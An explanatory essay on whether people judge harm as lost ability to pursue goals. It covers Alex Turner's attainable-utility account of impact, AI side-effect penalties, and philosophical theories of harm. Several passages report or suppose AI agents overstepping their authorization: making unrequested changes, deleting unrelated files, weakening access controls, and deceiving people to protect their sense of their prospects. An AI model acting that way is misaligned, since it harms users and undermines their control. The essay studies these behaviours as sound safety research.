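# Do human judgments of harm track lost ability to pursue one's goals?

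## The claim that harm is a loss of ability to get what one wants

Moral philosophers use "harm" broadly to mean an effect that makes things go worse for someone. People agree that a broken leg and a stolen bicycle are harms without needing a theory of what they have in common, but theories of harm differ. On one view, an event harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. On another, harm depends on what the person has a real opportunity to do or be. On a third, it depends on welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for them.

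Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from doing damage, came to the same question from engineering. They wanted to measure how much people would mind what a machine did, so they needed some idea of what people mind. In 2019 and 2020, the researcher Alex Turner proposed that people judge how much an event matters by how far it changes their ability to get what they want. If he is right, harm is a loss of that ability, and a machine that leaves that ability intact will do people little harm. This is largely a claim about psychology, and evidence can count for or against it.

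### Side effects, and why researchers wanted to measure impact

In this literature, a side effect is a change that an AI system makes to its surroundings although its task did not require it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in the way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the reward does not depend on the vase. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a robot crossing a room kicks a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to penalize that.

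A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would also have to think of every other kind of damage, such as scraped walls and shorted sockets. Amodei and colleagues saw two reasons to look for a more general penalty. Side effects are similar across very different jobs (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so one penalty might serve for many tasks. And a disruption is more likely to hurt than to help, since people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves. Turner had a larger aim. *Reframing Impact*, the illustrated series in which Turner set out the account, opens with a post that presents a good measure of impact as a possible safeguard against a powerful AI system with a badly chosen objective. The safeguard would work without assuming anything about what that objective is.

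The vase problem now arises in everyday use of language-model agents, which act through software tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of eleven models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made a change the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved what the user had asked for. In a typical case, a user asks the model to forward Alice's email about a plan, two emails fit the description, and the model sends one of them without asking. Ambiguous requests like this account for much of the total; when the request was clear, the share among successful runs was 4.1%. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) deals with coding agents that finish the job but delete unrelated files or weaken access controls along the way, which it calls "harmful success". *Small agents should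 know what their tools do* (2026) connects such behavior to the older research on side-effect penalties.

Authorization is a convenient standard because a program can check it, but it has no scale, and the office test does not score how bad the consequences were. A stray comment on an internal ticket and a message to the wrong company each count as one violation, but a measure of impact has to distinguish between them.

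The obvious way to build a robot that avoids harmful side effects is to penalize change to its environment, and Amodei and colleagues considered several versions of this penalty. Penalizing any difference between the room's present and starting states would give the robot a reason to resist every change, including changes made by other people. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot stood still works better, but the result then depends on how one describes the world. A spinning fan, for example, can be described as a constant feature of the room or as something that changes all the time. They also remarked that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. On that view, the concern is damage to other people's interests rather than physical change itself.

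### Turner's account

Turner began by asking why some things seem like big deals, and used thought experiments to explore the question. The reader imagines an event from the perspectives of different characters and judges how big a deal it is for each of them.

One character, XYZ, is a robot whose species values only collections of pebbles. One day all the pebbles on its planet turn into blocks of obsidian, which its species considers worthless. This is a disaster for XYZ, though a human would merely find it curious. In a second example, we learn that humans are being tortured on a distant planet. This matters to humans anywhere in the universe, but XYZ would not care even if it lived on that planet, so long as no pebbles were at stake. In a third, an asteroid strikes the Earth. This is a serious problem for anyone there, whatever their goals, because they can't collect pebbles or relieve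 suffering if they are dead. A human far away would still grieve, but a member of XYZ's species at a safe distance would not.

Turner used these cases to divide impact into two parts: value impact, which matters to agents with goals like one's own, as the ruined pebbles matter to pebble-hoarders, and objective impact, which matters to agents in general. A promotion at work has some of each, because the employee may care about the new position for its own sake and the extra cash is useful for almost any goal. "Objective" here means independent of goals, not that everyone is affected. A person who finds $100 is better off whatever their goals are, but the rest of the world is unaffected.

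Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, added that impact is comparative. News that the Sun will not explode would have an enormous impact on people who had grown up expecting it to, but none on people who never expected an explosion.

Turner's solution to all these cases is that people judge whether something is a big deal by asking how it changes their ability to get what they want. The technical term for that ability is attainable utility, which means how well an agent could do by a given goal from its present situation. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) defines it precisely for computer agents. A goal is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. The attainable utility of that goal is its optimal value, which is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can expect to collect from its present situation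 if it acts as well as possible. Attainable utility therefore depends on both the goal and the situation. An agent has one attainable utility for hoarding pebbles and another for relieving suffering, and an event can lower the first without changing the second.

The claim needs one amendment to account for human feelings, because people do not know their true prospects and can only hold beliefs about them. Turner concludes that we feel impact when we change our beliefs about how well we can get what we want. The example of the distant planet requires this amendment. The torture there had been going on all along, and the news changed only how good a world the listener thought was achievable.

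### The case against measuring physical change

Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2019), argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that earlier researchers had wrongly assumed that impact is mainly about how different the world becomes. Jumbling stars that nobody will ever be able to reach would be a huge physical change, but it would matter to no one here. Events can also matter to people while changing little. Turner had once favored a rule that defines impact as change in the identity of objects. The post lists counterexamples to it that came to mind in three minutes, in which few objects change their identity: losing one's keys, failing a critical exam, having one's heart broken and going blind.

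Two further arguments concern how people picture the world. Turner predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to someone who had no idea what anything is made of as to someone who knows physics, so the feeling does not seem to depend on a detailed physical description. The second argument draws on Turner's own experience. Some people who come to believe that everything consists of particles doubt for a time that love or anything else of value can be real. Turner had gone through such a crisis two years earlier and remembered being unsure during it what was a big deal. That uncertainty is what one should expect if the sense of impact depends on what one wants, because the crisis cast doubt on whether anything was worth wanting. A sense of impact based on a fixed inventory of the world should have been unaffected.

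This seems right as an argument against raw physical distance. One reader, Ricardo Meneghin, objected that no useful agent would measure distance so crudely, because its internal picture of the world would already ignore displaced air and give a lot of weight to people, so distance within that picture might work well enough. But then the measure depends entirely on the weights, which come from what the agent cares about, and that is close to Turner's own point.

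However, the argument rules out only one competing explanation. Someone who thinks harm is a drop in welfare will agree about the unreachable stars and the bonus. Turner concluded that attainable utility is the explanation of these intuitions, not just one of several, and the cases do not establish that. The three-minute list also includes getting really dizzy, which is odd to classify as a lost ability because it is so plainly a bad feeling.

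### The evidence that people judge this way

Most of the support is introspection, Turner's own and the reader's. Turner also asked friends strange questions, and reported that the 20 or so people who saw the first part of the series before publication shared the intuitions. There is no record of what each of them answered or how many hesitated. At the end of the series, Turner gave 95% credence to the claim that attainable utility theory describes how people feel impacted, the highest of seven such figures. Turner gave 65% to the claim that some version of the resulting method would solve side-effect problems for a very wide class of real tasks and for AI systems less capable than humans.

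Turner acknowledged that this evidence was weak and that some of the conclusions might hold only for similar people. Turner added that the aim was to find a measure for AI systems, and that any discovery about people in general would be a bonus. That is a reasonable attitude for an engineer, but the 95% figure still has very little evidence behind it.

Turner also ran an accidental test of this claim by asking readers to spend fifteen minutes deducing the solution from the examples before reading it. Several posted their answers. One gave almost exactly Turner's sentence, but said they might have picked it up from an earlier paper. Two proposed a large change in expected utility, which is close to Turner's answer. Another thought that whether something is a big deal depends on how surprising it feels, and another that it depends on how differently one must now act to reach one's goals. The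 readers did not all reach the same answer, even though they were familiar with the same ideas and worked from the same hand-picked examples.

### Counterexamples, and whether anything could count as one

The reader who thought in terms of changed plans gave the example of a taxi driver. When a passenger names a destination, this greatly affects what the driver does next, yet no address is better or worse for the driver than any other. Turner replied that the driver's attainable utility has not changed and that, when he imagines the scene, it feels like merely learning something. The example is not much of a problem for the claim about harm, since nobody thinks the passenger has harmed the driver. But it does show that "impact" in ordinary English covers both changes of plan and changes of prospects, and that Turner was describing only the second.

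A harder case involves a planet of aliens, some joyful and some suffering, in proportions that cancel out exactly by the observer's own morality. The observer learns that the planet was vaporized long ago. The reader said this feels like a big deal, even though it changes none of the observer's plans and the moral total stays at zero. Turner answered that under those assumptions it did not feel impactful at all. Introspection cannot settle which reaction is typical. The example also mixes the question of whether the aliens were harmed with the question of whether the news affects the observer, and a theory of harm should keep these separate. The happy aliens lost everything they wanted, regardless of the observer's moral total, and an observer who finds this momentous may be responding to that harm rather than to any change in the observer's own prospects.

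Another difficulty, which John Wentworth pointed out in the comments under TurnTrout's post, is that people can want things that depend on mistaken ideas, such as the happiness of ghosts. An AI system could protect people's believed ability to please ghosts by deceiving them, and it is unclear what protecting their real ability would mean. Turner gave the example of a man who is about to drive off a cliff. If he keeps thinking, he will realize this and lower his estimate of his prospects, so a machine built to protect that estimate would distract him. The driver would die without noticing the danger, so he would be harmed without any felt impact.

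Another commenter, Rafael Harth, suspected that nobody could quantify impact properly without a formal account of felt experience. Turner touched on felt experience elsewhere when discussing experiments in which researchers disabled rats' brain circuits for liking food but left those for wanting it intact. The rats ate as much as before but showed no signs of enjoyment. Turner imagined that permanently losing the ability to like things would be pretty terrible, but not the worst possible impact, because preferences about the wider world would remain. On this account, the loss of enjoyment is therefore one more thing a person would prefer to avoid.

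That move could make the claim true by definition. If "what one wants" includes whatever a person minds, then nothing a person minds can be a counterexample. A reader raised this objection, and Turner agreed that the claim is tautological, but said the point was to show something obvious that earlier work on impact had overlooked. *Reframing Impact* gives the same impression when it asks readers whether it makes sense to call the idea "impact", rather than whether it was what they had in mind beforehand. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, asked why one should analyze an English word instead of collecting situations in which an AI system does something undesirable and generalizing from those. Turner replied that the intuitions are clear-cut and lead to the behavior one wants from a cautious machine.

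But Turner also told a commenter that the theory describes why people find things impactful, and people don't assign 95% confidence to a definition. The theory involves two claims. The first stipulates a meaning for "impact", which no experiment can test. The second is that people's judgments rise and fall with changes in their ability to get what they want. This could turn out false, provided that researchers fix what people want before the event and don't add to the list afterwards. Only the second claim can help an engineer predict whether a machine that protects people's abilities will avoid what they regard as harm.

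### Two ways to measure a loss of ability

"Ability to get what one wants" can also be measured in two ways. A goal-based measure assesses how far a loss sets back the goals a person actually has, while an option-based measure assesses how far it narrows the range of goals the person could achieve, whether or not they want them.

Suppose a woman could take up any of four pursuits, and we rate how well she could do at each from 0 to 1: running 0.9, painting 0.8, singing 0.8 and chess 0.7. She cares only about running. In one case, the local painting studio closes and her rating for painting falls to 0. In the other, she injures her knee and her rating for running falls to 0.1.

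| | At the start | Studio closes | Knee injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Painting | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Singing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average of the four | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Option-based loss | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Goal-based loss | – | 0 | 0.8 |

The two events are equally bad on the option-based measure, but on the goal-based measure one is harmless and the other is close to the worst thing that could happen to her. Both measures multiply the drop in each pursuit by a weight and add up the results, so they differ only in the weights. The goal-based measure gives running a weight of 1 and the rest 0, while the option-based measure gives each pursuit a weight of a quarter.

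Turner's psychological claim is goal-based, since it concerns what people want. The AI methods that grew out of it rely on options because the designer often cannot say what the correct goal is. If a machine had no information about the woman and assigned each pursuit an equal probability of being the one she cared about, it would calculate an expected loss of 0.2 from either event, the same as the option-based figure. Turner and colleagues gave another reason for optimism: preserving options for arbitrary goals will often preserve them for the right goal, because abilities tend to increase and decrease together. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of death, which ends every pursuit at once. The knee and studio events, by contrast, each remove one ability and leave the rest.

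In the same interview, Filan raised a second gap. When a robot breaks a vase, the person can no longer put it on the table, but the penalty that Turner and colleagues designed tracks the robot's ability to pursue various goals, not the person's. Turner granted that a large part of the reason is convenience, because a designer knows what actions a robot can take but would find it hard to write down what a human can do.

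### Five test cases

Many everyday injuries cause pain, remove options and frustrate goals all at once, so they count as harms on any account. The accounts are easier to tell apart when a case involves only some of these effects.

Suffering severe pain for an hour, then recovering fully and having missed nothing important, is a clear harm to anyone who measures harm by how life feels. Measured by lost options, the harm is slight, because the person can do little during the hour but can afterwards do everything they could do before. Measured by goals, the answer depends on whether the person already wanted to be free from pain, which raises the worry about tautology again on a smaller scale.

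In the painting studio example, the runner loses an option she never wanted. This doesn't set back any of her goals and probably doesn't make her less happy. Someone who thinks options matter in themselves will still call it a loss, perhaps because she might have taken up painting at sixty.

A man spends a contented evening in a room, unaware that someone has locked the door, and the jailer unlocks it before he gets up to leave. His evening goes as it would have otherwise, and his beliefs about his prospects never change, but he could not have left while the door was locked. If people judge that he was harmed, they are tracking his real options rather than what he felt or his welfare.

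A loved one's serious illness leaves most of a person's options in place. A woman whose brother falls gravely ill can still run, sing and travel as before, apart from the time she spends nursing him, and that lost time hardly explains why the news is terrible. Her goals explain it easily, because she wants him to be well, and her grief explains it too. Whether the illness harms her as well as him, or only matters to her, is a separate question.

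In the last case, a man permanently loses the use of his legs and some years later reports being about as happy as he was before. The harm was real but is mostly over if judged by his feelings, and it is permanent if judged by his options. If it is judged by his goals, the answer depends on which goals one uses, because people revise them. Kaj Sotala, commenting on TurnTrout's post, described an athlete who has to give up sport because of a disability and in time finds other things to care about. Such a person has lost nearly everything by the goals he had on the day of the accident but may be doing well by the ones he has now.

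## Harm as being worse off than one would have been

Whether the man who lost the use of his legs is still worse off years later depends on what we compare his life with. He may be as happy as he was before the accident, yet less happy than he would be now if it had never happened. Many philosophers compare his life with the one he would otherwise have had. This is the deprivation account of harm, usually called the counterfactual comparative account. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, count it as one of the two most prominent accounts, though they reject it.

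In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) defends the view that an event *e* is overall harmful for a person *S* if and only if *S* is better off in the closest possible world where *e* does not occur than *S* is as a result of *e*. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the closest one without *e* is the one most like what actually happened. An event can be bad in one respect but good overall. A dentist's drill hurts, but if filling the tooth now saves the patient months of toothache, the visit does no overall harm. The size of a harm is the difference between the person's welfare without the event and with it.

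### Death and losses the victim never discovers

If a person has to feel a harm, it is hard to explain how being dead could harm anyone. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus concluded that death is nothing to us, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his reasoning. In this reconstruction, only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful ones are bad in themselves. Anything else is bad for a person only if it causes them painful experiences. Being dead causes none, because the dead have no experiences. So being dead is not bad for anyone, although dying may hurt.

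The usual reply goes back to Nagel's *Death* (1970), which argued that death is bad because of the life it takes away. People do not seem to mind unconsciousness or nonexistence as such. Nagel thought almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and immediately falling into a coma that ends in death twenty years later. He also held that Shakespeare has not suffered a greater harm from death than Proust just because he has been dead longer.

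If Nagel is right, a thing can be bad for people because it deprives them of something good, and Epicurus was wrong to assume that it must give them something bad. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, but it is bad for someone who sleeps through a wedding because of it, even if they never feel distress. Death can likewise be good or bad for someone even if they never experience being dead. In the encyclopedia's example, Hilda dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have had 25 more good years and then five of suffering. Her death harmed her because her life as a whole would have gone better without it. If those 25 years would have been miserable, dying was good for her overall.

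Even someone who cares only about pleasure and pain can accept this. Broome (2008), in *What is your life worth?*, pointed out that Epicurus's own hedonism implies that death normally harms you, and Wareham, in *Deprivation and the See-saw of Death*, also argues that the reply succeeds on hedonist terms. It is still puzzling when the harm occurs, since Hilda is not yet deprived of anything while she is alive and no longer exists afterwards. Broome answers that death may harm a person without doing so at any particular time. This is less odd if the harm lies in a comparison between the totals of two lives, because the result of that comparison does not vary by date.

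Nagel took a similar view of losses that the victim never discovers. He thought that a man suffers a misfortune if his friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, even if they treat him politely to his face and he never finds out. Nagel thought that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad, and that their distress would otherwise make little sense. Turner's claim about felt impact doesn't cover such cases, since it requires a change in the victim's beliefs, but a fall in the man's real prospects could still explain the harm.

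The counterfactual account easily explains why some undiscovered losses are harms. If someone destroys a letter offering a man a job he would have loved, the man is less happy than he would have been, so he is harmed even if only happiness matters. But the betrayed man may be just as happy as he would have been with loyal friends. Whether he is worse off depends on what being well off consists of.

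### What being worse off consists in

Philosophers usually choose not to specify what makes a person worse off. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, accepts Ben Bradley's rule that a theory of harm should not presuppose any particular theory of well-being. But *Harm as negative prudential value* objects that nobody can decide whether a person is worse off without relying on such a theory. Without one, the counterfactual account gives no verdict in cases where people disagree about well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard theories.

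Hedonists measure welfare by the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, how much an hour of severe pain harms someone depends on how intense the pain is and how pleasant the hour would otherwise have been. The closing of the painting studio doesn't harm the runner unless she would have come to enjoy painting, and the betrayal doesn't harm the man if his life feels the same either way. Many philosophers reject hedonism because of Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, which would give its users any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a big mistake. The encyclopedia warns against treating this as a quick refutation, since hedonists can question how much such intuitions are worth.

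On a preference theory, a person is better off when more of what they want happens, whether or not they know it has happened. The betrayed man wanted real friends, so he is worse off. An hour of pain is a harm because almost everyone in pain wants it to stop. (If one defines pleasure as an experience the subject wants to continue, the preference theory and hedonism become hard to tell apart.) The closed studio still doesn't make a woman worse off if she doesn't want to paint.

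Whether an event harms someone depends partly on which desires count. A furious boy who holds a gun to his head to spite his mother wants, at that moment, to pull the trigger, but it is implausible that doing so would make his life go best. This is a reason to count desires over a whole life. Simply adding them up is also a problem, however. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. Taking it would satisfy a long series of desires with no evident benefit. Some theorists therefore give more weight to desires about the shape of one's life, or count only desires that a person would still have if fully informed. Even then, according to the encyclopedia, a preference theory should count only desires that a person actually has. The studio's closing therefore harms the runner if she would in fact have wanted to paint at sixty and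 now has nowhere to do it, but not merely because she would want to paint if she knew more about painting.

A third approach lists goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. An hour of pain is a harm in itself if freedom from pain is on the list; otherwise it is a harm only to the extent that it interrupts something good. Some lists include autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. That gives the runner some reason to regret the studio, though not much, because she can still run, sing and play chess as she chooses. Critics find such lists elitist because they imply that things can be good for people who have no use for them.

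These theories differ more sharply over Nagel's example of a brain injury than over the studio. The injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant, whose few remaining wants a carer can satisfy. Nagel thought most people would see this as a severe misfortune for the adult himself. The loss may be small if judged by his feelings. There is no loss if it is judged by his present desires, but it is enormous if judged by the desires he had before the injury. It is also enormous if judged by a list of goods that includes knowledge, whatever he now feels or wants. The athlete who gives up sport and finds other things to care about raises a much milder form of the same difficulty, but he can still judge his new life for himself.

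The preference version comes closest to Turner's claim about ability. The runner's knee injury lowered her rating for running, which describes how well she *could* do, from 0.9 to 0.1. If she always runs as well as she can, she would have achieved 0.9 without the injury and achieves 0.1 with it, so the preference version gives a loss of 0.8, the same as the goal-based measure. But if she trains so little that she would have reached only 0.3, her actual running is worse by 0.2, while the goal-based measure still gives 0.8. The two measures match only when people make full use of their abilities, and when both measures use the same goals and compare the person's situation with the same alternative. An account of harm as lost ability therefore counts some losses that make no difference to how a person's life goes.

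### When something worse was coming

Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he had not sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. Batman would then have been even worse off, so on the counterfactual account the Joker did not harm him. Johansson and Risberg use this case against the account, and it is hard to disagree with them. Philosophers call this problem preemption, where one damaging event prevents another that would have done as much damage or more. Measuring harm by lost ability does not solve it, because Batman sees better with one good eye than he would have with none.

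Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, examines several replies using a case from Alastair Norcross. A man with a violent temper chokes a philosopher, but would have torn off the philosopher's arms if he hadn't used techniques from anger management. Fred Feldman's approach distinguishes the choking from the attack. The attack was harmful because without it the man would have left the philosopher in peace, but the choking was not, because without it he would have done something worse. Immerman objects that the choking, which in Norcross's telling partly crushes the victim's windpipe, was itself plainly a serious harm.

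Hanna proposed comparing the choking with what would have happened if the man had not acted on his basic intention to hurt someone. Without that intention, he would presumably have walked away. Immerman replies with a version of the case in which the man also has a delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat improves them. If he had not been trying to hurt the philosopher, he would have tried to help with the bat. That would have been worse, so the choking still counts as harmless under Hanna's proposal.

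Klocksiem (2012) argues in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* that claims about what would have happened depend on the context in which people make them. In a conversation about whether the man should have kept his hands to himself, the relevant alternative is that he does so. This seems true of how people talk, but it means that whether he harmed anyone may depend on who is discussing it, and some philosophers want a firmer answer. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against Norcross's version of contextualism.

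Immerman's own solution is to compare an action with doing nothing. If the man had done nothing, the philosopher would have been fine, so the choking was a harm. The same comparison handles the case of a friend who cheers someone up with kind words but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal that pleased her even more. The usual version of the account absurdly implies that the kind words harm her, and Immerman's does not. Designers of AI side-effect penalties often choose inaction as their baseline too. This baseline suits deliberate actions, but a heart attack has no obvious equivalent of doing nothing. Neglect is also difficult, because a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown leaves the swimmer no worse off than if the lifeguard had done nothing. Immerman discusses events and failures to act separately.

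### Harming and failing to benefit

Bradley devised a case in which Batman buys golf clubs, intending to give them to Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley found this implausible because merely failing to benefit someone is not harming them.

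Hanna argues that the account has fewer such consequences than it seems. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. If he had not made that decision, he might never have considered the gift, and Robin would have been no better off. Klocksiem makes a similar point about a man who buys a hat for a friend and then keeps it. If he was always likely to keep it, the world in which the friend gets the hat is fairly distant. But Hanna concedes that some changes of mind count as harms on the account, including Batman's if he would otherwise have handed over the clubs.

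Hanna thinks this is the right result. The Joker harmed Robin, if only a little, by persuading Batman not to give him the golf clubs. Batman's decision had the same effect on Robin, so if the persuasion harmed him, the decision did too. Stealing medicine on its way to a dying patient certainly harms the patient, although the thief only prevents a benefit. Anyone who still thinks the golf clubs are too trivial can say that an event is a harm only if it makes a person worse off by some minimum amount.

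Hanna also suspects that people call an act harmful more readily when they think it wrong or ill-intentioned. That would explain why the Joker seems to harm Robin but Batman doesn't. If this psychological claim is true, it is also a problem for Turner, because Robin's prospects fall by the same amount in both descriptions.

Johansson and Risberg have a version that is harder to accept. Batman owns two sets of golf clubs and gives Robin the slightly worse one, which is still very good. If he hadn't, he would have given Robin the better set. The counterfactual account therefore implies that this generous present harms Robin. Requiring a minimum loss before something counts as harm won't help much, since one can make the difference between the sets as large as one likes.

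The opposite difficulty arises with goods that nobody was going to provide. A person of ordinary intelligence would probably be better off as a genius, yet few people would call the lack of genius a harm. Nagel noticed that we have to set some limit on how real a possibility must be before missing it counts as a misfortune. People think it tragic that Keats died at 25 but not that Tolstoy died at 82, and blindness is no misfortune for a mole. But Nagel was not sure that what is normal should settle the question. If everyone were bound to die after six months of agony, the agony would be just as bad even though it happened to everyone.

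### Bradley's proposal and the rival accounts

In 2012 Bradley concluded from problems like these that moral theory should do without the concept of harm, which he called a "Frankensteinian jumble", and use better-behaved notions instead. If he is right, no single measure, whether based on welfare or on ability, will match people's judgments of harm in every case. An engineer might accept this and measure how much worse off an action leaves someone without deciding whether the word "harm" applies. But the engineer could then no longer use ordinary judgments of harm to show that the measure is good.

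*Harm as negative prudential value* calls Bradley's proposal premature and impracticable, because it is hard to see how moral theory could proceed without the concept of harm. It proposes instead that something harms a person if it is bad for them from their own point of view, without comparing their situation to any other. On this view, a vegan who unknowingly enjoys a meal containing meat is harmed, because she objects to eating animals. Like the goal-based measure, this account makes harm depend on what the person cares about, but it does not require the person to become worse off.

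Causal accounts are the main rivals to the counterfactual one. On these accounts, an event harms a person if it causes them to be in a bad state, but it is hard to say what makes a state bad. If the state must be bad in itself, killing someone painlessly is harmless, because being dead is not bad in itself. Rabenberg adds that a genius whom a brain injury leaves with average intelligence is not in a bad state, though the injury surely harmed her. If a bad state is one that is worse than the person's earlier state, the brain injury counts as a harm, but some other harms do not. Johansson and Risberg describe a mother who drugs her sick child so that he stays as ill as he was instead of recovering. She has obviously harmed him, though he is no worse off than before. A bad state could also be defined as one without which the person would have been better off, but then the slightly worse golf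 clubs count as a harm again.

Johansson and Risberg propose a simpler account, on which an event harms a person if and only if it adversely affects their well-being. Spraying one of Batman's eyes therefore harms him, even though the Joker would otherwise have sprayed both, while giving Robin good clubs doesn't harm Robin. Their account also handles events that only indicate a harm. Suppose that Robin is in pain and an all-knowing being comes to believe that he is. Because the being is all-knowing, it would have lacked this belief only if Robin had not been in pain, so the counterfactual account implies that the belief harms him. Johansson and Risberg's account implies that it doesn't, because the belief has no bad effect on his well-being.

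They do not define "adversely affect" but rely on the reader's existing grasp of it. For example, a stock market crash adversely affects the economy even if another crash would otherwise have come, but an expert's belief that the economy is in bad shape does not. They admit that their account may be less illuminating than its rivals. This is a limitation, because the account gets the cases right largely by leaving the reader to judge them, so nobody could program a machine to apply it. Turner's claim relies on the reader's judgment in much the same way if "what one wants" can include anything a person minds.

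### Adding a default

A programmable definition was the aim of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, because autonomous systems have no informal understanding of harm to fall back on. They represent a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on others, and assign a utility to each outcome. To this they add a default utility, a level against which to judge what happened. An event then harms a person if it meets two conditions:

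- The actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
- There is an alternative to the event such that the event, rather than the alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition handles preemption through its test for causation. In an example of Bradley's, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues let one hold some actual facts fixed while changing others. If one removes the heart attack but holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. It also harmed him, as long as the default is that he stays alive.

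They add a stricter notion of harm for cases in which the alternative would have been worse. A self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a crash that would have injured him more severely. The car harmed Bob, but if its only other option was to continue ahead, it did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If he is right and the model includes that option, the harm is strict. The definition does not settle whether he is right, but it shows that the disagreement is about whether the car had a better option.

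The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. Robin had no particular reason to expect golf clubs, so the default is that he has none, and Batman does not harm him by keeping them. If Robin were Batman's long-serving caddy and had received a set every season, the default would be that he gets one, and Batman would harm him by keeping the clubs. Beckers and colleagues compare this with tipping. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in America, where tips are expected, but not in a country where nobody expects them, even if the sums are identical.

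In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers turned the definition into a number. Write *d* for the default utility, *u*(*o*) for the utility of what happened and *u*(*o′*) for that of the better outcome under an alternative. The harm is then

max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o′*)) − *u*(*o*)),

using whichever alternative makes the result largest. In words, one takes the default or the best available outcome, whichever is lower, and subtracts what the person actually got.

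Alice's restaurant bill is $100. The waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, and the default utility is 0.2 because a 20% tip is customary. Alice can tip only with the cash in her wallet.

| Cash in wallet | Tip | Waiter's utility | Best possible utility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| $5 | $1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| $30 | $30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| $30 | $20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
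| $30 | $5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

If Alice has only $5 in her wallet and gives the waiter all of it, she does no harm, although the waiter gets far less than is customary. If she gives $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more is harmless, even though giving all $30 would be best for the waiter. By the same formula, a $5 tip when she has $30 does a harm of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 (last row). On the plain counterfactual account, a $20 tip would harm the waiter by 0.1 if Alice would otherwise have given $30.

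All of this depends on choosing the right default, and Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, because people who disagree about whether something is harmful often disagree about what the person was entitled to expect. But one can make the definition fit almost any judgment about a case by adjusting the default, so predicting judgments would require finding out beforehand what people treat as the default.

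In their medical example, the choice of default can change which treatment is more harmful. A drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery would restore full health, with a utility of 1, but carries a probability *p* of death, with a utility of 0. If the default is full health, the drug does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of *p*, so surgery is less harmful whenever the risk of death is below one half. But if the patient has been on the drug long enough to get used to it, Beckers and colleagues think 0.5 is a reasonable default. The drug then does no harm, and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5*p*. The patient's health and prospects are the same in both calculations, which differ only in what the patient has come to regard as normal.

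## Harm as lost options, capabilities or control over one's life

Judging harm by what a patient is able to do is one way to keep the judgment from depending on the patient's lowered expectations. Several philosophers and economists have based theories of harm or well-being on what people are able to do. These theories are closer to Turner's claim about ability than the deprivation account is, but they differ on whether losing an option matters to someone who never wanted it.

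### Interests, and what people need in order to pursue them

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg asked what the criminal law may forbid. John Stuart Mill had argued that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others, but this principle protects nobody's liberty if "harm" can mean anything one dislikes. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, and added that the setback must be wrongful before the law has reason to step in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006) mentions two setbacks that are not wrongful: losing a professional tennis competition and going out of business because a rival has a better product.

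Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, explains that people have an interest in something when they gain or lose depending on how it turns out. He calls long-range aims, such as writing a book or raising a family, ulterior interests. Welfare interests are interests in things that people need for almost any aim, such as health and enough money. His longer list of welfare interests in *Harm to Others* includes freedom from severe pain, some emotional stability and a certain amount of liberty.

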